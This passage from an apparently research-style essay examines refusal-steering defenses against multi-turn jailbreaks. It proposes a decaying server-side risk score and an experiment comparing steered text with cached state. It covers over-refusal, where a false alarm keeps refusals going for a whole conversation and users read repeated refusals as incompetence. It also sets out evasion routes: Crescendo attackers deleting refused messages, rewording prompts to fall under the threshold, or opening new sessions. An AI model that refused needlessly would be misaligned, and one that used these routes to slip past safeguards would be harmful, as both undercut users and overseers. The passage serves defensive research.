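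The simulated users became angrier on a fixed schedule, whatever the model said, so the study cannot show that the refusals caused the anger. Its models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are also old. The looping is still relevant to steering, because a constant refusal vector pushes every reply toward the same kind of answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated ones as incompetence. A method like ALTSTEER, which steers toward refusal and then toward a safe alternative, may leave a more useful reply in the conversation history than a bare refusal.

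### When to stop steering

Stopping as soon as one message looks harmless suits an innocent user who triggered a false alarm, but it also suits an attacker who sends one harmless message and then resumes. Never stopping, as in THRD's permanent refusal, makes every false alarm last for the rest of the conversation. A simple compromise lets an old score fade:

Rₜ = max(rₜ, λRₜ₋₁)

Here rₜ is the probe's new score, Rₜ is the score the trigger uses, and λ sets how quickly old risk fades. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and turn 6 scores 0.8. If every later message scores 0.1, Rₜ is 0.64 at turn 7, 0.51 at turn 8 and 0.41 at turn 9, so steering continues through turn 8 and then stops. A developer would have to choose λ by weighing the risk of resumed attacks against unnecessary steering.

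One option is to lower the steering strength as the score falls. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a gradual reduction might help in conversations longer than 20 turns, but they did not test this. A weaker vector should reduce repetition, but it may also become too weak to prevent harmful replies while the risk remains. A strength that worked at turn 6 also may not work at turn 8, because what a direction represents can change during a conversation.

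The defense should keep Rₜ on the server, outside the chat history that the user can edit. If the defense calculates risk only from the current transcript, a Crescendo attacker who deletes a refused message also removes the evidence. In the example above, a reworded sixth message that scored 0.45 would pass. With the stored score of 0.8, the trigger would use 0.64 and the defense would steer again.

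Writing a warning into the conversation would be less secure than storing a number on the server. Many services let an application send the full history with each request, so a user could delete the warning or replace the model's refusal with an invented agreement. Even an intact warning is only text, and later messages may lead the model to disregard it. A number on the server avoids both weaknesses if the server links it to the session rather than to a particular version of the transcript, but an attacker could still open a new session or account.

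Besides the score, the server could record which replies it steered and how strongly. It could then reprocess those replies before running the probe, or add them to the probe's training data. Jamil and Schmitt argue more broadly for preserving the user's declared intention, the unresolved risk and any boundary the model has already set, none of which a score alone would contain. If the user in their test later asks an ordinary question about dosage, a defense needs a record of the user's plan to judge the answer.

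Choosing a stopping rule on evidence would require the experiment that is still missing. Researchers could continue the same attacks and benign conversations from turn 7 in three versions:

| Version | Reply at turn 6 | Cache at turn 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unsteered | Computed without steering |
| Text only | Steered | Computed afresh without steering |
| Text and cache | Steered | Kept from turn 6 |

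Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of the steered text, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the cache. The control matters because the unsafe rate in *TAF-MED* fell by about ten points between turns 2 and 3 with no defense. Attackers would also need to respond to the new replies, since a fixed script cannot show whether they would find a way around the refusal.
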